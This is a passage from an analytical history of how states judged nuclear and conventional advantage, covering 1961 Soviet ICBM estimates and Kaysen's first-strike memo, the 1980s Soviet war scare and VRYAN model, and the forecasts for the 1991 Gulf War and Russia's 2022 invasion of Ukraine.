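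The agencies claimed good coverage of more than half of the area where ICBM sites were most likely. They concluded that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers that could fire at the United States. The lower figure allowed for the possibility that it could fire only a token salvo from a few launchers, and the higher one allowed for a few working complexes that nobody had found. The agencies had good reason for caution, because they had not suspected two of the five confirmed or possible sites before finding them, and many of the places they had suspected turned out to be empty.

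Their explanation was that the first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. They thought Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller missile. Analysts who had asked how many missiles Soviet factories could produce had missed this decision.

The agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, but much of the forecast was still guesswork. A typical new complex had eight launchers. The high case started with 25 working launchers and added eight complexes under construction and four about to begin, which makes 25 + 64 + 32 = 121. The low case started with 10 launchers and added six complexes under construction and two about to begin, which makes 10 + 48 + 16 = 74. The agencies had confirmed only three of these complexes, so most of the forecast launchers were at sites they had not found.

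The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented. He thought the Soviet Union already had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963. He argued that the first missile had been ready for more than 18 months and had tested well, so the Soviet Union must have deployed it in substantial numbers. He also thought the Soviet Union could adapt the new launch pads to fire the old missile. Among his other reasons, he took aggressive Soviet foreign policy as a sign of a substantial missile force. This was weak evidence, because a government bluffing about its missiles would behave the same way.

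The correction applied only to missiles that could reach the United States. The agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe, and were now more confident of that number. They noted that most of the Soviet ability to attack the United States came from bombers and submarines. Having few ICBMs therefore did not mean that the Soviet Union had little ability to retaliate.

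### A plan to strike first

In June 1961 Khrushchev demanded that the West negotiate a German peace treaty by December that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city". Tension increased when the Berlin Wall went up in August. If fighting over the city had escalated to general nuclear war, the United States would have had one plan to follow, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, called SIOP-62 that year.

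Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working at the White House, thought the plan unsuited to the crisis. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, a memorandum of 5 September, Kaysen (1961) wrote that the full American force would send some 2,300 aircraft and missiles with about 3,400 weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The planners expected it to kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population. He asked whether this was an appropriate next step after the defeat of a three-division attack across the East German border. An attack of that size would also be impossible to hide, so the Soviet Union would have time to retaliate.

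He and his colleagues sketched a much smaller attack. American missiles were too few, too unreliable and too inaccurate, so they relied on bombers and worked out the minimum number in steps:

1. The Soviet forces that threatened the United States used 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases, and at most 8 ICBM sites with two aiming points each. That made 88 aiming points.
2. The staging bases could wait for an hour, which left 62 aiming points for the first wave.
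3. Of these 62 points, 21 were close enough to another 21 for one bomber to hit two. The first wave therefore needed 41 bombers over their targets.
4. A quarter of the aircraft might turn back or be lost on the way, so about 55 would have to enter Soviet airspace.

The bombers would fly in from many directions, too low for Soviet air defences to work well, and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of one another. Kaysen estimated that the first attack would kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and perhaps not much more than 500,000, because most targets were away from cities and the bombs would explode in the air, which limits fallout. The United States would then tell Khrushchev that it would spare his cities if he spared American ones.

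Kaysen called his assumed loss rate of 25 per cent "quite arbitrary", and it did not account for losses to Soviet air defences. He acknowledged that there might be more missile sites than he had counted, that Soviet bombers might have moved to other bases or be in the air with bombs on board, and that missile submarines might already be at sea. He claimed only "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success", and said that detailed studies and exercises would have to test even that.

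Even a largely successful first strike might have been a disaster. Kaysen estimated that between 5 and 13 million Americans would die if just a few megatons reached American cities, because a small number of large weapons could destroy New York and Chicago. He hoped that the threat to Soviet cities would stop Khrushchev from firing his remaining weapons, but admitted that this was "a matter of speculation".

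Other figures from the same month give further reasons for doubt. Although SIOP-62 assigned several weapons to many targets, its planners expected, on average, only an 87 per cent chance that at least one would explode on a given target. At that rate, about 8 of Kaysen's 62 first targets would have survived. His memorandum also seems to have allowed 25 aiming points for the missiles threatening Western Europe, although censors have removed part of the passage. Two weeks later the intelligence agencies estimated that the western Soviet Union alone had about 75 such sites, finished or under construction. The plan might therefore have left America's allies exposed even if it had protected the United States.

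### Why the plan stayed on paper

According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001), Kennedy saw a summary of the proposal on 19 September, and his military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, sent the Joint Chiefs of Staff a list of questions that probably reflected the president's own. The questions included whether a limited first strike was feasible and whether the United States could attack the Soviet Union without also attacking China and Eastern Europe.

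Kennedy met his commanders the next day. General Power did not believe the new intelligence that the Soviet Union had only about 20 ICBM launch pads, and he wanted to resume U-2 flights. He also recommended striking first if nuclear war became inevitable and the United States had located the key targets. But his doubts about the count were a reason to think the United States had not yet located them. Taylor and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disagreed with Power about the number of missiles.

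Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles. A week later Lemnitzer told him that fuelled missiles with alert crews could launch in 5 to 10 minutes, unfuelled missiles in 15 to 30 minutes, and missiles on routine standby in up to three hours. Kaysen's bombers needed 15 minutes between the first bomb and the last, so the attack had a reasonable chance only against a force that was not on alert. Kaysen proposed to attack in the middle of a war over Berlin, when the Soviet force probably would have been on alert.

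In October Lemnitzer defended SIOP-62 as "far better than anything previously in existence". He thought American forces were too vulnerable for a more flexible plan, because weapons that might not survive an attack had to be used quickly. Burr takes his reply as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's proposal, which left Kennedy with no alternative to a massive attack. Paul Nitze, a senior civilian official at the Pentagon, also opposed using limited nuclear options to defend Berlin, according to *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter of a book about him.

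By the time of Kaysen's proposal, the United States knew roughly how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had, and the number was small enough to make a disarming strike worth considering. But it still did not know where every bomber and submarine would be on the day of an attack, whether 55 aircraft could cross the Soviet border unseen, or what Khrushchev would do with any weapons that survived. Kaysen's "fair probability" of success was far too low to justify an attack if failure could kill millions of Americans and the alternative was continued peace. The case against attacking was less clear if the alternative was SIOP-62, and Kaysen argued that this might be the real choice.

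### Telling Moscow

On 17 October 1961 Khrushchev withdrew his December deadline. Four days later Gilpatric gave a speech to business leaders. Kennedy had approved the speech to impress on Khrushchev the importance of negotiating. Gilpatric described the size of American nuclear forces and said that any Soviet move that brought them into play would be "an act of self-destruction". He added that the United States did not have to "accept at face value the Kremlin's boasts". He did not say how much the United States knew about the Soviet ICBM force or how it had found out, so he could disclose the American lead without revealing the satellites.

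A year later the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba. The speech may have contributed to the Soviet decision to put them there. While Washington appeared to believe in the missile gap, Khrushchev could get some of the benefit of a large ICBM force without having one. Gilpatric told him that the bluff had failed. The United States estimated that the new Soviet ICBM would probably not be ready until the second half of 1962. But the Soviet Union had hundreds of shorter-range missiles, which could hit American cities from Cuba.

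A good objection to this account is that Khrushchev knew how few ICBMs he had before Gilpatric spoke, so he already had a reason to move shorter-range missiles closer to the United States. In *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, Schwarz (2013) argues that American nuclear superiority itself, together with the deployment of Jupiter missiles within range of the Soviet Union, led Moscow to suspect that Washington found a first strike attractive. He argues that the suspicion was justified, since archives show that the Kennedy administration had strongly considered a first strike during the Berlin crisis. Some Americans had seen the danger. In May 1961 Kennedy received a memorandum in which Senator Claiborne Pell compared the Jupiters with a hypothetical Soviet deployment in Cuba.

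The speech probably mattered less than the imbalance it described, though it may have made Khrushchev act sooner. Their effects are hard to separate because a weaker state has much the same reasons to improve its position whether its rival has just discovered the weakness or has always known about it.

### The 1963 briefing

Kennedy also received estimates of the effects of nuclear war from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret body of the National Security Council. According to the National Security Archive, its annual studies covered the damage, deaths and political results of a war between the superpowers. The American Prospect (1994) interpreted the subcommittee's briefing of 20 July 1961 as evidence that the military had a plan to strike first. Burr, who later published excerpts from the subcommittee's report, describes a scenario in which the Soviet Union attacked by surprise in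 1963 and killed 48 to 71 million Americans outright. The excerpts are better evidence of what Kennedy heard, although other studies by the subcommittee had the United States attacking first.

One of these was the study behind the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963), which it prepared that August for Kennedy and the National Security Council. The subcommittee played out a series of wars beginning on 1 July of each year from 1964 to 1968. In one version of each war the Soviet Union attacked first, and in the other the United States did. These were the results for 1964:

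| | Soviet Union attacks first | United States attacks first |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons that strike the United States | 409 | 108 |
| Their combined yield (megatons) | 2,584 | 662 |
| American deaths (millions) | 93 | 63 |

A first strike by the United States would reduce the number of weapons that hit it by about 74 per cent but American deaths by only about 32 per cent. The subcommittee assumed that the Soviet Union would aim its remaining weapons at cities, where a few could kill a great many people. About 140 million Soviet citizens would die whether or not the United States struck first. The subcommittee concluded that neither country could escape "very severe damage and high casualties" in any of the five years, whichever attacked first.

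Some of its assumptions favoured the attacker. It assumed that the United States knew the location of at least 90 per cent of Soviet ICBM sites, and that neither side would launch its missiles until an enemy weapon had exploded on its territory. Other assumptions counted against a first strike. Both sides had been on high alert for days, so there was little surprise, and the American attack included Soviet cities, which gave the Soviet Union no reason to spare American ones. The subcommittee therefore did not test the small surprise attack that Kaysen had proposed in 1961, when the Soviet missile force was also smaller. Its results are strong evidence against a massive first strike from 1964 onwards, but weaker evidence about whether the United States had missed an earlier opportunity.

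The subcommittee also modelled the 1968 war with American forces that did not exist and were not planned. In this version, American missiles destroyed 99 per cent of the known unprotected Soviet missiles and 98 per cent of the known protected ones. Air defences stopped 95 per cent of the bombs and missiles carried by Soviet aircraft. Missile defences covered 23 cities, where 34 million people had blast shelters. The Soviet Union still hit the United States with 106 weapons and killed 51 million people. The largest share of the explosive power came from ICBMs that had survived the attack or that the United States had not located well enough to target.

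## Submarine tracking and the Soviet war scare, 1973 to 1985

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons that could reach the United States, and many Americans feared that it was pulling ahead. But Soviet leaders feared that the United States was working towards a superiority that would let it strike first. They probably knew more about the secret part of American strength than the American public did.

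### Listening for submarines

Submarines at sea are the hardest nuclear forces to find, so they are usually the best guarantee of a second-strike capability. The US Navy found Soviet submarines by their noise. From the 1950s it laid arrays of microphones on the seabed and connected them by cable to listening stations on shore. The low-frequency sound of a propeller or pump can travel hundreds of miles through deep water. Each array gave the direction of a noise, and the directions from two arrays crossed near the submarine. Aircraft or an American attack submarine could then search that area. The attack submarine could follow its target from behind, where the target's propeller noise drowned out the sound of its pursuer.

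The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American efforts to track submarines and mobile missiles had important successes during and after the Cold War. They argue that such forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe, and they dispute the common assumption that a state can easily build a nuclear force that would survive a first strike.

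The Navy learned from its patrols whether American crews could find Soviet submarines and keep up with them. Satellite photographs of Soviet ports could show how many submarines were away, and so roughly how many the Navy had failed to find. But the Navy could not test on patrol whether it would sink every missile submarine before any of them fired.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review, that only 15 to 18 per cent of Soviet missile submarines were normally on patrol or travelling to or from it. Most of the others were in port, where American missiles could hit them, and might have needed several days to prepare for war. Suppose that ten were at sea and the Navy had a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one before it could fire, independently of the rest. The chance of sinking all ten would be about 60 per cent. The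 Navy could rightly have called its tracking excellent, but a president who relied on it would have faced about a 40 per cent chance that at least one submarine would survive to fire.

American missiles were also becoming more accurate, which mattered most against missiles in hardened silos. Blast weakens so quickly with distance that halving a warhead's miss distance is about as effective against a silo as making the warhead eight times as powerful. In the late 1970s the United States announced a new land-based missile (the MX), a new submarine missile (the D-5) and a stealth bomber. Soviet analysts seem to have concluded that these weapons were for a first strike, since they were more than the United States needed to deter an attack. None of the three was in service by 1985, so Soviet fears were partly about future weapons.

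### American fears of inferiority

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, the director of the CIA, let a panel of outside experts study the same secret intelligence that his own analysts used. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel, which became known as Team B. It concluded that the official estimates had understated the Soviet drive for superiority. Some of Team B's estimates were much too high. It forecast more than twice as many Backfire bombers for 1984 as the Soviet Union actually had that year.

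Team B also considered whether the Soviet Union could detect American submarines without relying on sound. It found no evidence of a working system, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. General LeMay had argued similarly about missiles that the U-2 had not photographed, but failing to find something is not in itself evidence that it exists.

By the end of the 1970s many critics of American policy were warning of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the 1980s when Soviet missiles could destroy most American missiles in their silos. They feared that the president would then give way, because retaliating against Soviet cities would mean losing American ones. Ronald Reagan took up the warning in his 1980 presidential campaign. The critics may have been right about the silos, but destroying them would not have disarmed the United States, which also had bombers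 and submarines. For that reason, a commission Reagan had appointed under the retired general Brent Scowcroft judged in 1983 that the silos' vulnerability mattered less than the critics had suggested.

### Net assessment

In 1973 the Pentagon set up an Office of Net Assessment to compare American and Soviet strength. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, held the post until January 2015. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), the office gave the Secretary of Defense independent assessments of the current military balance, its trends, each side's advantages, and the problems and opportunities likely to follow.

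Soviet nuclear forces in the late 1970s show why judging a strategic advantage takes more than counting weapons. The Soviet Union had over 7,000 strategic weapons, but none of its bombers stood on runway alert, and preparing a large number of them would have taken many hours or perhaps days. Most of its submarines were in port. Missiles in silos carried about 4,500 of the weapons. Crews could launch 95 per cent of that force within several minutes, but only if the order came in time. American intelligence later simulated a surprise attack on these forces. From the results, the advisory board concluded that the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives.

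A Soviet general who had to destroy 6,100 targets would have found a quarter of that number of warheads, about 1,500, hopelessly inadequate. An American president deciding whether to attack would have found 1,500 too many to risk, since in the 1963 study for President Kennedy, 108 Soviet weapons were enough to kill 63 million Americans. The United States was therefore much better able than the Soviet Union to carry out its war plan, but it did not have a decisive advantage if that means being able to attack and escape disaster.

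The office's present status is unclear. On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close it, reassign its staff and cancel related contracts (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). His spokesman said the Pentagon would rebuild the office in line with the department's strategic priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). Hegseth restored it that October with a smaller budget and lower standing. But *Key Officials* (2026), a Department of Defense list dated June, still described the office and the director's post as disestablished and named no director after March 2025.

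### Eight minutes of warning

Soviet leaders knew how much their ability to retaliate depended on speed. In most of their simulations of an American attack that was not a surprise, their silo-based missiles launched before the American warheads arrived. A surprise attack would have been much harder to answer. Until the early 1980s, Soviet radars could probably give about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles and 5 to 15 minutes' warning of submarine missiles. By 1983, new radars and satellites had raised the warning time to about 30 minutes for land-based missiles and a little over 15 minutes for submarine missiles.

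Late that year NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The missiles had a range of 1,800 kilometres and could not reach Moscow from their planned bases, but Warsaw Pact sources credited them with a range of 2,500, and the Soviets calculated that they cut the warning time for an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources also believed that the missiles could land within 30 metres of their targets and burrow into the ground, so Soviet leaders feared for their command bunkers.

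Probably no more than three Soviet political leaders had the authority to order a nuclear launch. After an attack was confirmed, they might have had ten minutes to confer, agree and give the order, possibly while moving to a bunker. The Soviet leaders Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko all died between November 1982 and March 1985. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, seems to have doubted in public that sick old men could make such a decision. An American attack might therefore have succeeded only because the Soviet leaders responded too slowly. Neither side could have known in advance how quickly they would act.

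### A score for Soviet power

The Soviet Union also tried to measure the overall balance. In the mid-1970s the KGB, its main intelligence and security service, began developing a computer model called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and was using it by 1979. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive overall superiority, and they wanted a number that would show when it was close to that point.

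The advisory board's description of the model comes from intelligence reports, and censors have removed parts of it. The database had more than 40,000 weighted elements. They reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

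| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | Safe from an American first strike, with a desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model gave in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to one partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. However, the board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had made any plans based on the model, and could not tell how much the scores influenced it.

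The score was a poor guide to whether an American attack would succeed. American power was always set at 100, so the Soviet score could fall without any Soviet loss. If Soviet power stayed the same and American power grew by a third, a Soviet score of 60 would fall to 45. Economic growth could have caused such a fall even if the United States had built no new missiles and the Soviet Union could still have destroyed every large American city in retaliation. Labour and raw materials decided the Second World War because both sides had years to turn them into weapons, whereas a nuclear war might be over in a day.

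The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. It also gave them a precise answer to a vague question. But people had to choose the 40,000 weights and the danger level of 40, with no data from a nuclear war to test them against.

On Fearon's account, war should have been less likely in the early 1980s, because many people on each side thought their side was behind. But Soviet military writers believed that the side that launched a massed nuclear strike first would have an overwhelming advantage. A government that believed this and expected to grow weaker had a reason to attack early, even if its fear was mistaken.

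### The search for signs of an attack

In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a large KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He made strategic military intelligence the agency's top priority for the first time. Soviet military intelligence received the same task. Historians usually call this warning programme RYaN, but the advisory board used VRYAN for both the programme and the computer model.

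Andropov set up a special institute within the KGB to decide what officers abroad should look for, and he wanted the programme's first instructions ready by November 1981. Some officers in the field thought the instructions were poorly conceived because of the deadline. Many senior KGB specialists on the United States had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views, but they agreed that the United States might strike if it became much stronger than the Soviet Union, and many thought that events were heading that way.

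American agencies may have accidentally strengthened Soviet fears of an attack. The FBI told the advisory board that agencies running some double-agent operations had given the Soviet Union material on real or proposed military programmes. Soviet analysts, who were looking for signs of an attack, could have read some of it as evidence that the United States meant to strike first.

### The dispute over 1983

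In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and took other steps that the United States had previously seen only in real crises.

American intelligence agencies played down the danger. In estimates of May and August 1984, they wrote that they "strongly" believed Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. They regarded Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. This suspicion was reasonable because the Soviet Union wanted to keep the Pershing II out of Europe and divide the United States from its allies. Soviet politicians may also have exaggerated the threat to win a power struggle or to excuse the state of the economy.

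The advisory board disagreed in 1990, after reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews. It thought at least some Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid. Its best evidence was what the Soviet Union had said and done in secret, which would have been unnecessary for propaganda. Spies had received secret orders, and Andropov and his subordinates had told their own officers the same things that Soviet newspapers were telling the public. The armed forces had recalled reservists, held exercises on surviving a surprise attack and stopped sending soldiers to help with the harvest, a step they had last taken before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

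Later interviews also support the board's view. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that a contractor's 1995 study found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Soviet fear of an American first strike. In a 1972 exercise, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 per cent of their industry.

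The two sides are partly arguing about different things. There is strong evidence that Soviet leaders thought the United States was seeking superiority, and good evidence that some of them feared a surprise attack at some point in the 1980s. The evidence that anyone at the top thought Able Archer was about to become a real attack is weaker. Soviet commanders could have put aircraft on alert as a precaution against one they thought very unlikely. The board itself called its account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence.

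The board mainly criticised the analysts' method. It wanted them to list the possible explanations, give each a rough probability, and estimate the harm of wrongly rejecting each one. Suppose that in 1984 the chance that the fear was real was only 10 per cent, and that ignoring a real fear would do 50 times as much harm as taking a false one seriously. The expected harm would be 0.1 × 50 = 5 from ignoring the fear and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from taking it seriously, so the government should have treated the fear as real even though it probably was not. The board thought the officers in charge of Able Archer were right not to respond to the Soviet alert, but the officers had decided on instinct because nobody had warned them what the alert might mean.

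### Showing a secret advantage

A state whose lead rests on a secret capability cannot prove the lead without putting it at risk, but a rival who does not know about the lead has no reason to give way to it. A government that announced it could follow Soviet submarines would have shown the Soviet Union that it needed quieter ones, whereas Gilpatric could boast in 1961 without revealing the satellites.

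In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that other scholars have been too quick to assume that states keep such capabilities secret. They found that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if another could do the same job, or if the rival is unlikely to be able to counter it. Suppose revealing a capability would bring a political gain worth 10, and the capability would be worth 100 in a war. If a countermeasure would make it useless, the state should reveal it only if the chance of a countermeasure is below 10 per cent. If the state has another system that could do most of the same job, it might lose only 20 to a countermeasure, and it could accept a chance of up to 50 per cent.

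States can also reveal only part of what they have. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken uses the B-1, F-117 and B-2 aircraft to show how a government can choose what to reveal and when. Partial disclosure reduces the risk, but it gives the rival less reason to believe that the rest exists.

A state cannot reliably test its advantage by revealing it and watching how the rival reacts. If the rival backs down, the state learns that the rival is frightened, but not that an attack would work. If the rival does nothing, it may already have a countermeasure, or it may be hiding its alarm. If the rival changes its forces in response, the state learns something about the advantage it had, but the change has also altered that advantage.

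The Soviet Union learned about American submarine tracking through espionage, without any deliberate American display. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold naval secrets to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s and later recruited a colleague, Jerry Whitworth. The advisory board wrote that the Soviet Union learned a great deal from their spy ring about American success in following its submarines. The US Navy was keeping that success secret from the American public at the time.

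The Soviet Union had time to respond. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. They could launch within three hours by October 1980, and within 20 minutes by some point between 1982 and 1985. The Soviet Navy was also building quieter submarines and keeping many of those that carried missiles close to home, where the Americans found them harder to follow. The board did not establish how much of this was due to Walker. But until the FBI arrested him in May 1985, the US Navy was estimating how long its lead would last without knowing that the Soviet Union had been reading its secrets for more than 15 years.

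## Two wars that tested a presumed balance: the Gulf in 1991 and Ukraine in 2022

No two states have fought a full nuclear war, so nobody can check Kaysen's estimates or the 1963 briefing against a result. Conventional wars allow such a check. In 1991 the United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait with far fewer deaths than any published forecast had predicted, and the American advantage proved much larger than the Americans had realized. In 2022 Russia planned to overrun Ukraine in ten days and failed, having greatly overestimated its advantage.

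Neither lead was a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. The 1991 coalition beat one army in one region and left Saddam Hussein in power. The Soviet Union could still have destroyed American cities. Even a quick victory in Ukraine would have left Russia facing NATO.

### The casualty forecasts

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the number of Americans who might die in a war to free it soon became a political question. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects the main predictions:

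| Forecaster | Date | Method | Dead and wounded | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, according to the press | September 1990 | Reportedly Pentagon computer models | 20,000–30,000 | Not given |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | November 1990 | Casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the low case |
| Joshua Epstein, military analyst | December 1990 | Mathematical model of combat | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
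| Medical staff of the American command for the Middle East | December 1990 | Not given | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | January 1991 | Judgement of the quality of the two armies | Not given | Under 1,000 |

The defence consultant Edward Luttwak warned Congress that thousands would die and called a ground assault on the Iraqi lines "madness", according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

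According to the defence analyst Stephen Biddle, the coalition sent 795,000 troops to the Gulf and lost 240, including 148 Americans. Brookings' *Counting Casualties* puts American deaths at just under 400, but attributes only about 150 to direct enemy action and the rest to accidents and friendly fire. Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) notes that the best published forecast of losses was about three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Some official projections were reportedly off by a factor of more than 200.

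Posen, Epstein and Mearsheimer all expected the coalition to win within about three weeks of fighting on the ground, so they recognised its advantage but underestimated its size. That size matters to a government deciding whether to fight, because a war that is worth 150 deaths may not be worth 7,000. The British were more confident. According to *Lessons of the Gulf War*, they were the most relaxed members of the coalition, and those who knew their history struggled to think of a regular war in which the odds had so favoured their side from the start.

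### Why the forecasts were too high

Some forecasters assumed a different campaign from the one the coalition fought. The earliest official estimates were probably based on a frontal attack on Kuwait by one Army corps and marines. The Bush administration, partly because it feared the casualties, approved a larger force and a plan to go around the Iraqi flank. The outside experts did not foresee that the coalition would bomb Iraq for more than five weeks before attacking on the ground. But the change of plan cannot explain the whole error, because the military's medical staff still expected 7,000 deaths after the government had approved the new plan.

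Earlier wars were also a poor guide to the coalition's losses. Its death rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, which was itself a very one-sided victory. An analyst who applied the Israeli rate to 795,000 troops would have forecast more than 2,400 deaths. No earlier war had pitted well-trained crews with heat-sensing gunsights, guided bombs and complete control of the air against an army that had none of these. Forecasters could study each advantage separately but had no data on what would happen when one side had them all.

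The lack of data is only part of the explanation, because some forecasters did better than others with the same history. Anderson, in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, found that planners at Third Army, the Army's headquarters in the Gulf, greatly overestimated casualties because they relied on Army doctrine. The military historian Trevor Dupuy and his colleagues came much closer with a method based on data from past battles. Mearsheimer, who used no model, also came closer than the official modellers. He had correctly judged that the Iraqi army was much worse than the American one. After the war, the RAND analysts Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal wrote that combat models rested on a "base of sand".

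Exercises could be just as misleading. At the National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, American units with the Army's best tank, the M1A1, have fought hundreds of mock battles against an American force playing an enemy with Soviet-designed T-72s. The mock enemy almost always wins. It is skilled and makes very few mistakes, so the exercises show how American troops would do against an excellent opponent, which made them a poor guide to a war with Iraq.

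### How much the victory owed to Iraqi mistakes

After the war, most commentators credited American technology, but others, including Mueller (1995) in *The Perfect Enemy*, thought the Iraqis had simply not fought. Mueller complained that well-known accounts of the American success had paid almost no attention to Iraqi morale. Epstein said his own forecast had failed because the Iraqis "didn't resist".

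Biddle thought both explanations were inadequate. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 fought back, more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. The elite Republican Guard even counterattacked. The best American equipment cannot explain the low losses, because marines in tanks from the 1960s lost fewer tanks than the Army did. Poor Iraqi skill does not fully explain them either, since many earlier armies fought about as badly and their opponents still suffered loss rates at least ten times higher.

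Biddle argued that the new technology made mistakes much more damaging, and that the Iraqis made many. His main example is the battle of 73 Easting, on 26 February 1991, in which three American cavalry troops attacked a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were easy to see on the flat desert, and American shells went straight through them. The observation posts also failed to warn the brigade. When the first tanks blew up, many crews seem to have thought it was another air raid and run for the shelters.

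Military researchers had reconstructed the battle minute by minute from surveys of the ground and interviews with the participants. They then refought it on a computer, changing a few conditions at a time:

| Iraqi mistakes | American forces | Simulated American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, tanks not dug in | As in the real battle | 2 |
| No warning | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Tanks not dug in | As in the real battle | About 2 |
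| Neither | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
| No warning, tanks not dug in | No heat-sensing sights | 16 |
| Tanks not dug in | No heat-sensing sights | 39 |
| No warning, tanks not dug in | No heat-sensing sights or control of the air | 40 |
| No warning, tanks not dug in | Strung out by a badly managed advance | More than 25 |

Correcting only one of the Iraqi mistakes made little difference, because the Americans could exploit the other, but when the Iraqis corrected both, the same American force lost more than 70 per cent of its vehicles. An analyst who estimated the value of American sights, American training and Iraqi errors separately and then added the results would therefore get the wrong total.

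These results come from a computer model of one battle, and Biddle acknowledged that simulation is no substitute for observing real events. Still, his argument casts serious doubt on inferring the size of the American lead from the war's result. The coalition learned only how well it could do against an army that made these mistakes. Against a competent army, on Biddle's account, its losses might have reached or exceeded the pre-war forecasts.

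### What Russia expected in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The best published account of its plan is *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and two colleagues, 2022), which draws on captured Russian orders and Ukrainian General Staff data. Two of the four took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and much of their evidence is still secret. All four ask readers to treat the work as testimony rather than scholarship.

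Russia intended to defeat Ukraine in ten days, occupy it, and be ready to annex it by August. According to a schedule captured from one Russian tank army, its soldiers would be dealing with "individual scattered units" after ten days. The planners thought Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops. They expected Ukrainian officials to flee or be captured, and thought they could control everyone else through the supply of heat, electricity and money.

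Much of this came from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, which had been planning the occupation since July 2021. It drew on large surveys that suggested most Ukrainians were politically apathetic, distrusted their leaders and worried mainly about the economy. But people can distrust their government and still fight an invader. The surveys also gave reason for caution about Kyiv, the city Russia most needed to take. Opinion there was markedly different, with high trust in civil society and voluntary organisations, according to *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, a study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

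The FSB relied on the army for its view of Russian strength. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, assured the security services that his forces could do the job. He told British officials that Russia had reached parity with the United States in conventional forces. The Russian government seems to have badly misjudged its own strength, which a government should know better than anything else about a war. Zabrodskyi and colleagues describe a military culture that rewards dishonest reporting, which would keep bad news from the people who most need it.

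### What happened

Russia deceived Ukraine about where the main attack would come and had a twelve-to-one advantage in forces north of Kyiv, but it failed to take the city. Ukrainian artillery did much to stop the attack, and after about five weeks Russia gave up on Kyiv and concentrated on the Donbas, in the east.

The secrecy that made the surprise possible also badly damaged the Russian army. Most units received their orders no more than 24 hours before the invasion. They set out short of ammunition, fuel, food and maps, and many soldiers drove into Ukrainian towns with unloaded weapons. Columns converged on the same roads and blocked them. So few people knew of the plan that nobody seems to have challenged its assumptions, and it had no alternative if one of them was wrong.

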